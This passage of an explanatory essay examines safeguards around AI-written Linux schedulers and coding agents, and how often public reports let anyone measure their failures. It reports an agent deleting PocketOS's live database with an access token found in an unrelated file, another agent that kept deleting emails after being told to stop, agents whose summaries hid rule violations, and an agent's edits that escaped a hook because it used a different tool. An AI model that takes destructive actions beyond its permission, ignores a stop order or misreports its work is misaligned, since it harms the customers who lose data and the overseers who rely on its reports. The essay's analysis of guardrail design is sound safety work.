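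The Linux kernel lets a scheduler set this waiting limit as high as 30 seconds (Linux kernel source code, 2025). The kernel would then keep a scheduler that ran a task for an instant every 20 seconds, even though the computer would be almost unusable.

According to the documentation, the system's integrity is maintained no matter what the loaded scheduler does. In *sched_ext*, a set of repairs, the framework's maintainer describes a case where it wasn't (Heo, 2025). The machine had many processors and many tasks that could each run on only a few of them, so every processor had to search through long queues of tasks it couldn't run. The processors blocked one another so badly that the switch to the fallback never finished. A minimal example scheduler that comes with the kernel was enough to lock up the machine, without any LLM-generated code.

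Heo gave each processor its own fallback queue and made the kernel abandon long searches once it starts removing a scheduler. Separate queues created a new risk, because a bad scheduler might already have piled most tasks onto one processor, so he added code that spreads the tasks out again. In a test with 192 processors and about 20,000 tasks, the repaired kernel removed such a scheduler in about a second, whereas tasks hung without the repair. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'sched_ext-for-6.19'* confirms that version 6.19 includes the changes.

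### Schedulers written by LLMs

In *Towards Agentic OS*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested Claude Code without any framework around it. They gave it an empty folder, full permissions and a request for a scheduler that runs tasks in the order they arrive. One of three attempts succeeded, taking 33 minutes and costing $6. Of the other two, one produced pseudocode, and the other produced a program that only traced scheduling activity. The agent needed administrator rights and could have crashed the machine during testing.

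Zheng and colleagues' own system, SchedCP, takes those rights away. A new scheduler has to pass the kernel's verifier and two further checks: an analysis that tests for neglected tasks and unfairness, and a trial in a small virtual machine. SchedCP then introduces the scheduler gradually and reverts to the old one if performance drops. Generating a scheduler this way took 2.5 minutes and cost $0.45. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many faulty schedulers each stage caught, so the value of the extra stages is hard to judge.

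In *MorphSched* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the LLM writes four of the seven source files in a fixed project, including all the scheduling decisions. The easiest way for it to speed up one program is to starve the others, so *MorphSched* accepts a scheduler only if it meets a speed target and background work keeps a required share of its normal throughput, such as 85 percent.

In tests of 120 combinations of machine, main program and background load, the accepted schedulers improved the main program's performance by an average of 26.5 percent over the Linux default. The LLM made 69 attempts at writing schedulers for a selection of these combinations, and 12 failed to compile or pass the verifier. Of the 57 that passed and ran, 24 met their targets and 33 did not, so more than half were not good enough to use.

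One published scheduler identifies background work by the name `stress-ng`, the tool that generated the load in the test. Background programs on a company's server have other names, so the scheduler would treat them as ordinary tasks. Zhang and colleagues intend each scheduler for one specific setting, so this isn't a bug, but a company would have to generate and test its own.

The researchers acknowledge that their checks don't prove the schedulers correct, and they recommend longer stress tests before production use. They ran their experiments on Linux 6.17, which predates Heo's repair, but on far smaller machines than his.

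### A deleted database

For Borg, a valid answer is a machine with room for the job. A coding agent that edits files, runs commands and calls online services has no comparable definition of a valid answer. The same command to delete a database can be a disaster or the right way to clean up after a test.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test version of the software, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It sent the command using an access token it had found in an unrelated file, but the volume held live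 customer data.

The deletion took nine seconds, and *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account. Together, the two accounts show the state of each limit at the time.

| Limit | State at the time |
|---|---|
| Safety rules in the project's configuration | Present, but only as instructions to the agent |
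| Separation of test and live systems | Bypassed: the agent had a token that worked on both |
| Permissions of the token | Too broad: it gave access to the whole account |
| Confirmation before deletion | Absent from the API, the interface that programs use |
| 48-hour delay before deletion | Present in the dashboard that people use, absent from the API |
| Backups | The deletion made the customer's backups appear unavailable, but Railway's separate disaster backups survived |

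Railway already offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, and a token limited to the staging environment would probably have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made it too easy to create a token with broader access. A delay would have let PocketOS undo the command, though it would not have stopped it. Railway later restored the data from its backups.

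Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier because of the same missing delay. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost*, an employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. On May 1, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced a 48-hour delay for the API as well.

In another post, Abdelwahab describes a Railway function that deletes a volume immediately if the delay setting is off or some required information is missing. A safer default would be to delay the deletion or return an error when information is missing. Nobody has reported that the existing default played a part in the PocketOS case.

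When PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed and broken its rules. That text is weak evidence about the cause, because an LLM can produce a plausible confession whatever happened. The token's permissions and the API's behavior are better evidence, since people can check both.

### Permission checks with gaps

Some developers now run fixed checks on what their own agents do, and a few have reported failures. Markus Eisele describes one in *AI Coding Agent Guardrails* (DZone, October 2026). He wanted an agent to edit a program's source code and tests but not its configuration, so he wrote a *hook*, a small program that runs before an editing tool and can block it. The agent made the requested changes and the test passed, but the hook never ran because Eisele had attached it to a tool named `write_file` and the agent had used `apply_diff`.

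Both edits were to permitted files, so the gap did no harm. Eisele extended the hook to four editing tools, but it then blocked a legitimate change because the tool's input was not in the format he expected. After fixing that, he had to handle symbolic links, which are files that point to other files, because a link inside a permitted folder could lead to the protected configuration. Shell commands were still unchecked when he wrote the article.

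Listing every tool that can change a file is difficult, because a shell can run almost any program. It would be more reliable to have the operating system deny the agent write access to the configuration file. This would cover every tool, provided the agent can't change its own permissions.

Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, avoided Eisele's problem by reversing the default. His personal assistant can use only the tools on his server, and the server treats each tool as able to change data unless its description marks it as read-only. The server holds any action by a tool not marked read-only until he confirms it on his phone, then carries out exactly what he approved. If he forgets to label a new tool, he may get an unnecessary confirmation request, but the tool can't change data without his approval.

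Lambert believes this kind of control would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, but that depends on what other tools the agent could use. The agent used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, so a confirmation step that covered only a list of special tools would have missed the deletion. Requiring confirmation for every shell command would have caught it, but a coding agent runs so many that people might soon approve them without reading them.

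### Written instructions compared with checks

Instructions are easier to set up than hooks, and they work better than some developers expect. In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, Glenn Gillen set out to show that agents ignore written rules. His example was a rule that code that handles web requests must not access the data layer directly. He ran a few hundred sessions with five models from two companies, with and without an automated check.

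Current models mostly followed the rule when it was in their instructions, but a model from the previous generation broke it almost every time with the same instructions. When a model broke the rule, its code still passed all the functional tests and it reported no problem in its summary of the work, so only the check revealed the violation.

Gillen recommends starting with an instruction and adding a check for the rules that matter most. His own check reads only the imports written in the code, and an agent with shell access could delete the check's configuration. His results apply to one small Python program, but they help explain how an agent with written safety rules could still delete a database. An agent that follows a rule in 99.9 percent of sessions breaks it in about ten of every 10,000, which may be acceptable for a rule about code style but not for one about deleting customer data.

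### Which failures test the design

In some accidents, only an instruction restrained the agent. These accidents support using a fixed framework, but they can't show how well one works. Lambert mentions one from February 2026, when an agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. The PocketOS deletion mostly belongs in this group. Railway's API checked that the token was genuine, but no fixed code checked whether the agent should be deleting anything.

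Four of the cases above do involve fixed code that was supposed to prevent the problem.

| Fixed protection | What went wrong | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the default Linux scheduler | The switch could get stuck on large machines | Lockups |
| Checker for proofs about eBPF programs | It accepted some invalid proofs | None: researchers found the bugs |
| Eisele's hook | The agent used a tool that the hook did not cover | None |
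| Railway's 48-hour delay | It covered the dashboard but not the API | Outage at PocketOS |

In the first two cases, the fixed code itself was faulty. The hook and the delay lacked what Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, because the agent could get the same result another way. Both agents used a tool that was available, and nothing in the reports suggests that either was trying to get around the protection.

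Railway's delay is a borderline case. The company had never claimed that the delay applied to the API, but a customer who had seen the undo button in the dashboard could easily have assumed it did.

### Why public reports give no failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of opportunities, and the public knows neither number. Suppose newspapers have covered 10 accidents. If they cover half of all accidents and agents have run a billion sessions, the rate is one accident per 50 million sessions. If they cover 1 percent and agents have run 10 million sessions, the rate is one per 10,000, or 5,000 times as high.

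Reports favor dramatic events such as deleted databases. A blocked deletion usually leaves only a line in a log, and harmless gaps may go unnoticed. Eisele found his only because he looked at the agent's tool calls after a successful session. Kernel developers also fix many security problems without public disclosure, according to Chen and colleagues' study of eBPF.

Even a large collection of known bugs can give a misleading picture of where bugs occur. In the same study, the bugs found by Syzkaller, a program that tests the kernel with automatically generated inputs, were concentrated in a small part of the code that runs eBPF programs. The verifier and compiler may therefore have fewer recorded bugs partly because the usual tests are worse at finding them there.

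Many sources can also report the same accident with different details. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, lists "significant data loss" in its AI-generated summary, but Railway says it recovered all the data. Anyone counting incidents by severity would have to choose between these accounts, and a count of news articles would include this accident several times.

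Companies that run these systems could calculate an accident rate from their own logs, which can include successful and rejected actions as well as accidents. Neither Google's account of Borg nor Railway's account of the deletion includes such a rate.
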